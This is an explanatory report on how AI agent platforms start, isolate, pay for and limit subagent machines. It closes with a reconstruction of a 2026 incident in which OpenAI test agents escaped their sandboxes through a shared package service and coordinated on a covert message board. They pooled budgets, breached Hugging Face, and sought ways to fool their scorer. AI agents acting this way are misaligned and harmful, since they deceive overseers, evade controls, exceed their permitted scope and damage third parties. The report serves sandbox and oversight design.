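Cognition's *Devin September '24 Product Update* (2024) introduced MultiDevin for enterprise customers. In this first version, one manager split a task among up to ten workers and merged the successful results. In March 2026, the company opened a more flexible version to all users. In *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), Cognition calls the subagents "managed Devins". Each is a full Devin session with its own VM, terminal, browser and development environment.

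One suggested use is checking every page of an application after a redesign. The session that the user started acts as coordinator and assigns one page to each managed Devin. Each managed Devin opens its page, tests the buttons and forms, and takes screenshots. The coordinator then combines their findings into one report.

While the managed Devins work, the coordinator can send them corrections, read the full record of what they did, and check how many agent compute units (ACUs) each has used. The ACU is Cognition's billing unit for enterprise customers, and covers the agent's actions plus a usually small amount for machine time. If a managed Devin goes off course, the coordinator can put it to sleep or end it. Cognition says the platform wakes the coordinator when a child session finishes or needs input, so it doesn't have to stay awake to supervise.

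A managed Devin starts with an empty context and a separate machine, so the coordinator has to send it whatever it needs. Cognition's *Dynamic Workflows* describes a related feature in which Devin writes a Python script that starts the agents and includes each agent's results in the next one's instructions. By default, each agent gets its own VM and can't see the coordinator's files, so the agents exchange code through Git branches. The script can also run agents on the coordinator's machine, where they share its files, including unfinished edits. These agents compete for memory, and the script has to keep them from editing the same files.

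### Who approves the split

Cognition says Devin splits a large task when that makes sense and, by default, starts the child sessions without asking for approval. A user who wants to review each batch first has to turn off a setting called "Auto-approve child sessions". With Dynamic Workflows, the user by default has to approve the script before it runs, and an enterprise administrator must first enable the feature. Both features can start many full sessions on separate VMs, so the difference is hard to justify on grounds of cost.

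A session can also start without a person. Cognition says that sessions started by an automation in Linear, a tool for tracking software tasks, can start and manage child sessions. With automatic approval on, a new ticket could therefore lead to several new machines before anyone looks at it. Administrators can withhold the necessary permissions from chosen users, but ordinary members have them by default.

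The number of sessions that can run at once depends on the customer's plan, but Cognition's *Billing* gives no figures. A sample prompt in the launch announcement instructs the model to run ten at a time, but the prompt doesn't enforce that limit.

Cognition's documentation implies, but does not state, that managed Devins can start managed Devins of their own. It says every Devin session can start them, and a managed Devin is a full session. Cognition's *Devin release notes for 2026* (2026) also mention a menu that lists the sessions above a session's parent, which makes sense only if sessions can be nested at least three levels deep.

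Cognition documents a nesting limit for the subagents in its command-line tool, which run on the user's own computer rather than in separate VMs. By default, they can't start further subagents, which Cognition says is "to prevent unbounded nesting". A developer can raise the permitted depth in a custom profile. Cognition has not published a depth limit for managed Devins, which do need new machines.

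### Wide Research: Manus decides when to split

Manus launched its version in July 2025. Manus' *Introducing Wide Research* presents it as a way to give each user a hundred times more computing power for tasks that involve hundreds of similar items, such as a comparison of business schools. A later post, Manus' *Wide Research*, describes the process:

1. The main controller breaks the request into independent subtasks.
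2. The system starts a subagent for each one. It is a complete copy of Manus with its own VM, internet connection and tools, and an empty context.
3. The subagents work in parallel and report only to the controller.
4. The controller combines their results into one report.

The subagents never communicate with one another, which Manus argues keeps one subagent's mistakes out of the others' work. But the controller still combines their results, so a made-up figure can reach the final report if the controller doesn't catch it. Manus also claims, without giving measurements, that a single agent starts to fabricate results at about the ninth item.

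Manus users can't directly request that a task be split among subagents. Manus' *What is Wide Research?* says the feature "only supports automatic triggering", which means the system decides whether a task is suitable. The document doesn't mention asking the user to approve the number of subagents. By default, Devin also decides whether to split a task, but its users can ask for a particular split or require approval.

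Manus limits each subtask to 50 credits, its billing unit, and runs up to 20 subtasks at once. The second limit conflicts with the company's earlier post, which claimed that a job with 500 items gets 500 subagents and that 50 items take about as long as 5. With 20 at a time, 50 items need three rounds and 500 need 25. If each round took ten minutes, the 500-item job would take more than four hours.

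The cap of 50 credits per subtask also allows a high total. A job with 100 subtasks can use 5,000 credits, and one with 500 can use 25,000. The system chooses the number of subtasks, so it also determines the maximum cost.

### Why a cap on each subagent doesn't limit the total

The total grows much faster when subagents start their own, as in the earlier example where a fan-out of four led to 84 machines. In general, suppose each agent may start *b* others, down to *d* levels below the first. The number of agents, including the first, is

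*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*<sup>d</sup> = (*b*<sup>d+1</sup> − 1) / (*b* − 1)

With *b* = 10 and *d* = 3, that gives 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents, each with its own machine. If each subagent may spend up to *c*, together they may spend up to *c* × (*N* − 1). The following table applies Manus' cap of 50 credits to such a tree, which is hypothetical because Manus describes only one level of subagents.

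| Levels below the first agent | Subagents | Maximum with 50 credits each | Maximum with a shared budget of 5,000 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 110 | 5,500 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 55,500 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 555,500 | 5,000 |

A shared budget keeps the total spending limit the same however many agents there are, because they all draw on the same balance. If agent *i* has spent *x*<sub>i</sub> and the budget is *B*, the system must keep *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>N</sub> ≤ *B*.

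A parent can achieve the same result by dividing its own allowance. If it has 1,000 credits and keeps 200, it can give its children at most 800 in total, and they have to divide their shares the same way among any children of their own. No branch can then spend more than it received. Devin's coordinator can set an ACU limit for each child, but Cognition doesn't say whether this comes out of the coordinator's own allowance. If it doesn't, the coordinator can give the same generous limit to every new child, so the agent requesting the machines would also decide how much they may cost.

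The system also has to reserve credits before a subagent starts. Suppose 100 credits remain and 20 subagents request permission at once, each with a cap of 50. If the system only checks that 50 credits remain, all 20 can start and together could spend up to 1,000. If the system sets aside 50 credits for each subagent before starting it, only two can start.

A cap on running time limits spending only loosely. Cognition limits a workflow run to seven days, but twenty agents at $5 an hour each would cost $16,800 in that time.

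A cap on each session also does not limit how much repeated sessions use in total. Cognition's *Devin can now Schedule Devins* (2026) introduced sessions that Devin schedules for itself, for jobs such as weekly release notes. Hourly sessions capped at two ACUs each can use 1,440 ACUs in a 30-day month. Only a limit on their combined use would stop them sooner.

### Devin's tree of budgets

Cognition launched such a spending limit for enterprise customers in October 2026. A company sets a monthly ACU budget for its whole account and can divide it among departments and teams, in a tree up to three levels deep. Usage counts against the team's budget and every budget above it. As soon as a budget runs out, work stops for everyone it covers.

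In an example from Cognition, the account has 100,000 ACUs a month and the engineering department has 30,000. The head of engineering can temporarily raise the payments team's limit to 6,000 but can't raise the department's own limit. The team limits can add up to more than 30,000, because the department's limit still applies to their combined use.

A team can use only as much as the smallest balance at its own level or any level above it in the tree. Suppose the payments team has used 2,000 of its 6,000 ACUs, the department has used 29,000 of its 30,000, and the account has used 60,000 of its 100,000. The balances are 4,000, 1,000 and 40,000, so the team's agents can use only another 1,000 ACUs in total, however many sessions they run.

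This budget tree follows the company's structure, not which agent started which, so a single runaway task can use up a whole team's monthly budget and stop colleagues' work. Limits on individual users reduce this risk. If child sessions count as usage by the person who started the coordinator, a 200-ACU user limit also covers everything the coordinator starts. But user limits apply separately in each budget, so in another of Cognition's examples, a developer can use 1,000 ACUs on a migration project and a further 200 on developer tools.

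Administrators can also accidentally weaken a user's limit. Users may request a higher limit, and an administrator can have the system approve these requests automatically up to a maximum. If the administrator leaves the maximum blank, the system approves any amount, and only the shared budgets above the user still limit that user's spending.

When a budget runs out, no new session can start, and running sessions go to sleep rather than having their machines deleted. Work can resume in the next monthly period or when an administrator raises the limit, but the release notes say that users can resume a session for only 14 days after it goes to sleep. For example, if the monthly period starts on 15 November and the budget runs out on 20 November, the next period begins 25 days later, so users can resume the sleeping sessions only if an administrator raises the limit within those 14 days.

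Smaller customers have a simpler spending limit. Their plans include a quota of work, after which they use prepaid credits. According to Cognition, sessions pause when both run out. The prepaid balance works as a shared budget only if automatic reloading is off, because otherwise the system buys more credits whenever the balance runs low.

### Outposts: a queue for the customer's own machines

Customers can also limit how many machines they provide. With Outposts, as with Cursor's self-hosted pools, the agent loop stays in the vendor's cloud and the agent's commands run on the customer's machines. An outpost is a named queue of sessions. For example, a user whose session has to speed up the training of an AI model could choose an outpost called `gpu-h200`, which sends work to servers with Nvidia's H200 processors.

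Each machine runs a worker that claims sessions from the queue. *N* workers can serve *N* sessions, and the rest wait. If a worker fails before it is ready, its claim expires and the session returns to the queue.

Customers can keep permanent machines or create one for each session. Daytona, a company that rents out sandboxes, provides sample software for the second approach. The customer runs the orchestrator, a program that works much like E2B's dispatcher for Cursor. By default, it claims a new session only if fewer than five are running. It creates a sandbox with two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory for each session it claims. The orchestrator stops the sandbox but keeps its disk when the session sleeps, and deletes the sandbox when the session ends.

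A separate cleanup process removes sandboxes whose sessions no longer exist, so a crash doesn't leave machines running indefinitely.

In Daytona's setup, the sandbox receives only a credential for its own session, not the key that creates machines or the token for the queue. Cognition's basic setup has a weakness similar to that of Cursor's sample script, because the worker program that receives the token for claiming sessions runs on the same machine as the agent's commands.

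Permanent machines also need more care. A worker that finishes one session goes on to the next, so files or logins from the first may still be there unless the customer cleans or replaces the machine in between. The agent also has the permissions of the user account that runs the worker. Cognition leaves isolation, access control and recovery to the customer. For customers with strict security needs, it recommends a separate environment managed by Cognition.

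Coordinators can also block their own subagents if both run on the same outpost. If five coordinators fill an outpost's five places and each starts subagents there, the subagents can't begin until a coordinator gives up its place. With Daytona's software, a coordinator gives up its place when it goes to sleep, by default after five minutes of inactivity. If the coordinators stayed awake while they waited, the subagents would never start.

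### What twenty subagents cost

Cognition doesn't publish an hourly price for its VMs. Its *New self-serve plans for Devin* lists individual plans at $20 and $200 a month and a team plan starting at $80 a month. Each price covers both model use and machine time. The blog post *Is Devin AI Free?* reports that customers pay "API pricing" for extra use, which suggests a price close to what developers pay for the models directly.

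For a rough estimate, we can combine two figures from earlier sections. Jang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes and $2.50 in tokens for a long browsing task. E2B charges about 10 cents an hour for a sandbox with two virtual processors. Suppose a coordinator starts 20 subagents, and all 21 agents use that amount of time and money:

| Cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
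| Tokens | 21 × $2.50 | $52.50 |
| Active machine time | 21 × 0.5 hours × $0.10 | $1.05 |
| Idle time, if machines stop after 5 minutes | 21 × 5 minutes × $0.10 per hour | $0.18 |
| Idle time, if machines run for a 60-hour weekend | 21 × 60 hours × $0.10 | $126.00 |

Tokens make up about 98% of the cost if the machines stop promptly. This fits Cognition's statement that machine time is typically a small fraction of total usage. Even if a machine with more memory cost three times as much, active machine time would come to only about $3. But if nobody stops the machines over the weekend, their idle time costs more than twice as much as the tokens. This estimate leaves out any storage charge for stopped machines.

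The balance is different for GPU machines, which cost far more per hour. Cognition says sessions on GPU or Windows machines may sit idle for 30 minutes before they go to sleep. After a 30-minute job, that idle time doubles the machine bill.

The same assumptions give a token bill of about $2,780 for the tree of 1,111 agents, plus $56 for active machine time. Leaving all the machines on over a 60-hour weekend would add about $6,670. A limit on tokens alone would not cap that cost, so a shared budget has to include machine time and still apply after the agents have finished.

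On Cognition's individual and team plans, users can link a ChatGPT subscription to pay for OpenAI's models, but machine time still counts against their Devin quota. Users who do this have to check both accounts to see the full cost of a task.

For large workflows, Cognition recommends first trying a small part of the work, such as three modules, to see how many ACUs each agent uses. If three modules use 12 ACUs, a hundred similar ones should use about 400. A customer could set the budget a little above that figure so that the run stops early if the number of agents grows unexpectedly.

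## Kubernetes Agent Sandbox: requests checked against templates and quotas

Cursor's self-hosted pools and Devin's Outposts leave customers to write their own rules for granting a machine. Agent Sandbox provides a standard way to write such rules for Kubernetes, the open-source system that many companies use to run containers across a group of servers (a cluster). Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced it as an official Kubernetes subproject. An administrator describes the permitted kinds of machine in templates, the agent's software requests one, and Kubernetes applies its ordinary access rules and quotas to the request.

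The machines can provide desktops. Agent Sandbox's *Computer Use* describes one ready-made sandbox with a remote desktop, a code editor and a terminal, and another in which a Gemini model operates a browser.

### Four objects

Kubernetes users describe what they want in a record called an object, and a program called a controller makes the cluster match it. Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* defines four kinds:

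- A `Sandbox` is one machine with a stable name. Underneath, it is a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes places containers on a server.
- A `SandboxTemplate` is the administrator's description of one kind of machine. It sets the software image, the processor and memory limits, the isolation layer and the network rules.
- A `SandboxWarmPool` keeps a chosen number of sandboxes from one template ready for use.
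- A `SandboxClaim` asks for one sandbox from a named warm pool.

The template determines whether a sandbox is a virtual machine. According to Agent Sandbox's *Overview*, the project leaves isolation to other software, such as gVisor or Kata Containers. Kata Containers runs each pod in its own small VM. Without such software, a sandbox is an ordinary container.

A claim now names a pool, but when Kubernetes (2026) described the format in March, it named a template. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox CRDs*, the reference for Google's managed edition, still uses the template form, so operators who move between the two versions have to adjust their claims.

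### One claim from submission to deletion

Agent Sandbox's *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS* works through an example on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in which each user gets an agent in a separate Kata VM. A manager's harness could follow the same steps to get a machine for a subagent:

1. The administrator submits a template and a warm pool, and the controller boots the pool's VMs.
2. A client program submits a claim that names the pool. The API server, which receives every request to the cluster, checks that the client may create claims and that this one is well formed.
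3. The controller assigns a waiting VM to the claim and writes the VM's name into the claim's status, where the client can read it. In the example, this takes a couple of seconds.
4. The controller boots a replacement to bring the pool back to its set size.
5. The client sends work through a router, a small proxy that forwards each request to the VM named in its header. The template's network rules block connections from anywhere else.
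6. The client deletes the claim, or the claim expires. The controller then deletes the VM.

The VM never goes back to the pool, so a subagent can't find files or logins left by an earlier one, as it might on a permanent Devin worker.

A claim determines who gets a machine, but it doesn't restrict who can send the machine instructions. The example's router accepts requests from anyone who finds its public address, which is acceptable only in a demonstration, according to the documentation. For any other use, an operator has to add a token, but the example's Go client library can't send one yet.

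Warm pools also make large bursts practical. InfoQ (2026) reports start times under one second on Google's managed edition and quotes a founder of the AI app builder Lovable as saying it can start hundreds of sandboxes per second. That rate probably describes peaks, since Lovable's users create more than 200,000 projects a day, or about 2.3 per second on average.

### What the requester can choose

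A claim has no field for the image, the isolation layer, the amount of memory or the network rules. By default, the template also forbids a claim from adding environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start and often contain passwords. An administrator can allow them, but a claim that adds any has to wait for a new machine, because Kubernetes can't add variables to a pod that is already running. The same rules apply to extra storage.

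Sandboxes made from a template start without a Kubernetes access token unless the administrator enables one, so a hijacked subagent can't use its machine's identity to claim more machines. This stops a tree of agents from growing more reliably than a depth limit does, as long as nobody gives the subagent a token another way.

The requester chooses how long the machine runs. A claim without an expiry time never expires, and the template can't set a maximum because the project deliberately left lifetimes out of it. If the harness crashes, its subagents' machines can stay up until someone deletes them. An administrator could prevent this with an admission policy (a custom rule that the API server applies to each request) that rejects claims without an expiry time.

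How a template change affects existing machines depends on the kind of change. If an administrator adds a browser security fix to the template, claimed machines keep the old version. By default, so do the machines waiting in the pool, so the next few subagents still get the vulnerable browser. The `Recreate` setting replaces the waiting machines immediately. New network rules apply to every running machine made from the template, so an operator can cut off network access for all of them during an attack.

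### An eleventh claim under a quota of ten

According to Agent Sandbox's *Documentation*, Kubernetes quotas and role-based access control (RBAC), which defines what each account may do, apply to sandboxes as usual. Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart* calls the template "admin-owned" and the claim "user-facing", which suggests how to divide the permissions. The harness's account needs to create and delete claims. It shouldn't be able to edit templates or pools. It also shouldn't be able to create a `Sandbox` directly, because it could then write the whole description, including the image and isolation layer.

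In this example, the operator gives one task its own namespace, a named section of the cluster, and allows ten claims in it:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: ten-machines
  namespace: task-812          # every agent on this task claims here
spec:
  hard:
    count/sandboxclaims.extensions.agents.x-k8s.io: "10"
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxClaim
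metadata:
  name: subtask-11             # ten claims already exist
  namespace: task-812
spec:
  warmPoolRef:
    name: browser-desktops     # the only choice of machine
  lifecycle:
    shutdownTime: "2026-10-30T15:00:00Z"
    shutdownPolicy: Delete     # remove the record as well
```

The API server finds ten claims in `task-812` and rejects the eleventh, so no machine starts. The harness receives an error and can pass it to the manager's model, which can wait for a subagent to finish or give the subtask to one that already has a machine. The quota counts every claim in the namespace, so it covers the whole tree of agents.

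The last line of the claim matters because, by default, an expired claim stays on record after its machine is gone and still counts toward the quota. Ten such records would block every new request even if no machines were running.

A quota on memory or processors limits claims less directly, because machines waiting in the pool already count towards it. When the quota is full, a claim can still take one of those machines, and Kubernetes refuses only when the controller tries to start a replacement.

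Neither kind of quota limits the total number of machines used over a long task or the spending on model tokens, and neither do Cursor's caps on simultaneous agents.

Operators who would rather queue a request than refuse it can use Kueue, a Kubernetes queueing tool. The Agent Sandbox documentation gives an example with a total quota of one processor core and 1 GiB of memory. Two sandboxes that each need half the quota can run, and a third waits. Managers that hold sandboxes while their subagents queue for more can block one another, as Devin's coordinators can on a full outpost. AgentTier, a separate project, refuses requests that exceed a cap. It can set one cap for all sandboxes in a namespace and a tighter one for those that run agents.

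### Checking the sandbox as well as the claim

A template protects a cluster only if the template itself is safe. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides a rule that checks every new `Sandbox`, including those the controller creates for a claim. The API server rejects a sandbox that doesn't use gVisor, runs as the administrator account, can open the host machine's files, carries a Kubernetes token or lacks processor and memory limits. The project's tests submit 17 sandboxes that each break one rule, and the API server rejects them all. These tests show that the rules work as written, but they don't test whether gVisor would withstand an attack.

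The API server accepts a claim before the policy blocks the claimed sandbox. The error appears in the controller's log, so the client could be left waiting for a machine that will never arrive. A harness that submits claims needs a time limit on that wait. Operators who prefer Kata have to change the sample policy, which accepts only gVisor.

### Who submits the claim

An agent's own process can submit claims through the project's Python and Go libraries, or separate software can submit them. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* uses the second design for Anthropic's Managed Agents. Anthropic's servers run the agent loop and put work in a queue, and a dispatcher in the customer's cluster submits one claim for each item. The model can create work, but it never contacts Kubernetes and can't request a different kind of machine.

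The machine is already running when the dispatcher assigns it a session. It listens on a network port until the dispatcher sends it a session ID, works only on that session, and disappears when the session goes idle.

The pod holds one credential, the key to the customer's Anthropic environment, and the dispatcher uses the same kind of key to read the queue. If the agent's commands can read the pod's key, a hijacked session might be able to take other sessions' work. Cursor's sample script has the same weakness.

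A client may also need broader permissions than those required to create a claim. Crabbox's *Agent Sandbox Provider* describes a tool that claims a sandbox, then copies in code and runs commands with `kubectl exec`. An administrator usually grants exec permission for a whole namespace because the pod's name isn't known in advance. Unless each user has a separate namespace, one user's client could run commands on another's machines.

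### Requests by name, by placement and by command

Cloudflare lets a program request a sandbox by name. The call `getSandbox(env.Sandbox, "agent-session-47")` returns the sandbox with that name, starting it if it isn't already running. A harness that crashes and retries with the same name therefore gets the same sandbox instead of a second one. But if the harness lets the model choose names, the model can start more sandboxes by using new names, or put two subagents in the same sandbox by reusing a name.

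With Cua, a request can optionally specify the location, the kind of machine and the isolation software. Cua tries the user's own computer first. Once that computer is full, new sandboxes go to the cloud if the user has linked a cloud account and set an hourly budget, provided their costs stay within that budget. The budget limits spending per hour, so $2 an hour still allows $48 a day. The budget matters more since Cua closed its own hosted service on 18 October 2026, because cloud sandboxes now run in customers' accounts.

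Cua's requester can also ask for `runc`, a plain container, even where gVisor is available. This is convenient for a developer on a laptop, but in a shared cluster it would let the software that needs to be isolated set its own level of isolation.

Cloudflare is testing a design in which the model chooses where to run code each time it calls the tool. In *Your agent needs a computer, not a container*, Carey and Carroll introduce a library that gives an agent two options that work on the same files. One is a container with full Linux, and the other is an isolate, a lightweight compartment for JavaScript that starts very quickly. Carey and Carroll say the best models choose well but give no figures.

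| System | What the request names | Who chooses the isolation layer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Sandbox | A warm pool | The administrator, in the template | Quota on claims in a namespace |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | A sandbox by name | Cloudflare, which uses containers | Cloudflare's own limits |
| Cua | Location, kind and engine | The requester, or the defaults | Hourly budget for overflow to the cloud |
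| Cloudflare's test library | A place to run each command | The model, from the developer's list | The places the developer has listed |

### Secrets that stay outside the machine

A machine requested by any of these routes may need to log in somewhere. Cloudflare can keep the password or token out of the sandbox by having a proxy, much like the one in *Tracekit Box*, add it at the network layer. For example, when a program in the sandbox sends a request to a company's code server, the proxy looks up the server's name in the developer's rules, adds the token and forwards the request.

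A hijacked agent can't copy the token and use it later from another computer, so its access ends with the sandbox. But while the sandbox exists, the agent can do whatever the token permits. If it asks the server to delete a code repository, the proxy adds the token to that request. Cloudflare's rules are small programs, so a developer could have them add the token only to read requests, or only to requests for one repository. Even then, a hijacked agent could read the repository and send the code elsewhere.

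Some of Agent Sandbox's examples put secrets inside the machine. The Gemini browser sandbox takes an API key with each task. In the Azure example, every VM receives the same model provider key as an environment variable, so one hijacked agent could leak the key they all use.

### Egress policy

Agent Sandbox's default network rules allow connections to the public internet but block the cluster's internal addresses and the metadata server, from which a machine can obtain cloud credentials. These rules protect the operator's network but do little to protect the user's data, which a hijacked agent can upload to any public website.

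The Azure example sets its own network rules, which are looser than its documentation claims. The documentation says the agent can reach its model provider "and nothing else", but the rules list only ports, and Kubernetes treats a rule without destinations as permission to contact any address on those ports. The open ports include 443, which nearly every website uses and which internal services such as the Kubernetes API server may also use. The VM also holds the shared model key, which could be stolen and sent out through that port.

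At the other extreme, the project offers a hardened template that allows only DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses. That may suit a program that processes local files, but a browser couldn't load any websites. An operator can instead allow only a list of permitted sites. Standard Kubernetes rules can't match an external site's name, so this requires an extra tool, such as Google's `FQDNNetworkPolicy`. Some clusters also lack the software that enforces network rules and silently ignore them. An operator can check this quickly by trying a forbidden connection from inside a sandbox.

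It is hard to list in advance every site that a subagent will need to compare hotels across the web. Templates help because a manager can give subagents different kinds of machines. One warm pool could have open internet access and no logins, for research. Another could reach only the booking site and hold the user's session there. A malicious page found during research would then have no session to steal, though it could still plant false information in the results that the manager passes on. The booking subagent could still make the wrong booking, since the site treats a mistaken click the same as an intended one.

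### Choosing an isolation layer

Operators who run code for many customers worry most about the shared kernel, because an attacker who escapes one container can reach other customers' work. In Superuser, which is published by the foundation that hosts Kata Containers, a speaker named Kaiser cites the XZ backdoor as a reason not to trust even familiar software inside the sandbox. The backdoor was malicious code hidden in a widely used compression tool.

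Running each sandbox in its own VM addresses this but has drawbacks. On Azure, Kata sandboxes start noticeably slower than ordinary containers, which is why the example needs a warm pool. They run only on Microsoft's version of Linux and on server types that can run one VM inside another. The operator also has to state each sandbox's memory needs accurately, because Azure sizes the VM from that figure, and a browser that needs more may crash. gVisor doesn't need a nested VM, and Google uses it in its managed Agent Sandbox.

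Carey and Carroll, however, argue that the world has far too little computing capacity to give every user's agent a container, and they want agents to need one for less than 10% of their work. Cloudflare has sold isolates for years and stands to gain if Carey and Carroll are right. Isolates suit agents that edit files or write JavaScript, but a full Linux desktop still needs a container or a VM.

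### Google's Agent Compute Engine

In October 2026, Google announced a service meant to make VMs cheap enough for this purpose. Google engineers Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) argue in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* that existing cloud machines weren't built to run hundreds of millions of agents. The service gives each agent a microVM. It keeps the harness that calls the model in a separate system, as Menow's *Google explique comment il donne un ordinateur isolé à chaque agent IA* explains.

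Most of the saving comes from suspending idle microVMs. According to ServerNews' *Google Cloud представила Agent Compute Engine*, the service detects when a microVM is idle, suspends it, and restores it when the agent needs it. Google says this lets one server hold many more agents than it could with traditional VMs. The service can also take snapshots, fork a machine and return it to an earlier state, which would suit retries like MACU's.

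Login details stay outside the microVM. When the agent has to log in to an application, the Agent Gateway service fetches the user's credentials and presents them on the agent's behalf. As with Cloudflare's proxy, a hijacked agent can't steal the password but can still act in the application as the user. If the application leaves a session cookie in the agent's browser, forking the microVM could also give each copy the same access, as with TClone's clones.

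Menow also points out that separating two agents' files doesn't limit which websites each agent may visit. Google plans to let developers set each machine's system image, identity, network access and lifetime, much as an Agent Sandbox template and claim together do. Customers can't yet check how strict those controls are. EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026) reports that Google already runs its Gemini work agent on the service and plans a customer preview in the coming months, with no firm date or price.

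## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: separate agents that were not isolated from each other

Giving every agent its own sandbox doesn't isolate the agents from each other if all the sandboxes depend on one shared service. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each confined to its own sandbox. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

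Two reports published on 26 August reconstruct the events. OpenAI wrote one. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, which evaluates the safety of AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it.

### Three boundaries around each agent

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

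The agents needed to install software but weren't supposed to reach the internet, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and let all the sandboxes use it. OpenAI says it isolates most agents from each other during training and testing, and lets agents delegate work to other agents only in some runs.

| Isolation from | How OpenAI tried to enforce it | What happened |
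|---|---|---|
| The host | A container for each run, inside a VM | Two agents took full control of the VMs around their containers. Others later took over a server that ran the package service. |
| The internet | Network controls, with the package service as a go-between | Agents got out through the package service. |
| Sibling agents | Separate containers and no collaboration tool | Agents left messages for one another in the package service. |

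All three boundaries failed, but the one between sibling agents was the weakest. Agents had to exploit software flaws to get past the other two. They exchanged their first messages in May using only the password that OpenAI had given every sandbox for installing packages. METR notes that the package service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

The agents left their messages in the package service, outside the VMs, so a stronger VM around each agent would not have closed this channel.

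The package service also provided a way around the network controls. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of its VM tried to reach the internet directly, and the controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package service.

### Warnings from May to early July

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent couldn't complete its task because it needed a protein database file that wasn't available in its sandbox. It left the first message in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden connections.

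On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff investigated and traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this period as a series of warnings that the company missed or didn't act on.

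The agents' traffic then grew so heavy that the service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and removed the shared password. This erased the old messages, but OpenAI says the managers responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board. The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

Agents were exchanging messages again the next day by a different method. Most of them ran an unreleased research model that had been in training while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI later found that the model's training had rewarded such improvised communication, so the model kept the habit even though rebuilding the service had removed the messages.

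### From a message board to an attack

The main new message board appeared on the evening of 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many of the agents went to the board because they had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

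The agents soon organized themselves much like a manager and its subagents. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and that second agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that came from the second agent. Some agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks, and chose recruits that had nearly used up their budgets. OpenAI had set a budget for each agent, but the agents could hand work to each other and so continue a project after one budget ran out.

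The attack on Hugging Face developed over four days:

- On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board.
- Early on 11 July, the same agent found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server disclose private data. Hundreds of agents switched to this work. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.
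- By 12 July, less than 13 hours after first running commands on one server, agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's server clusters. In all, they ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Many, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early the previous day, and METR couldn't establish why.

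More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, but METR found that this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

### Two companies investigate the same break-in

Hugging Face discovered the attack first. On 16 July, it announced that it had contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

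OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Agents there were taking over the company's own servers and reading stored passwords and keys. Some of them ran a different internal model and had regained administrator access to the package service with keys that earlier agents had left in it. The earlier agents' access therefore outlasted their runs, and deleting their sandboxes would not have removed it.

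On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in to its own systems, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests and disabled 311 areas of the package service that agents had used for messages. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

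### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show them how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

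METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough, because the two motives overlapped and METR had no time to check the classifications in detail. Still, METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had the flags. It also suggests that better protection of the answers would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

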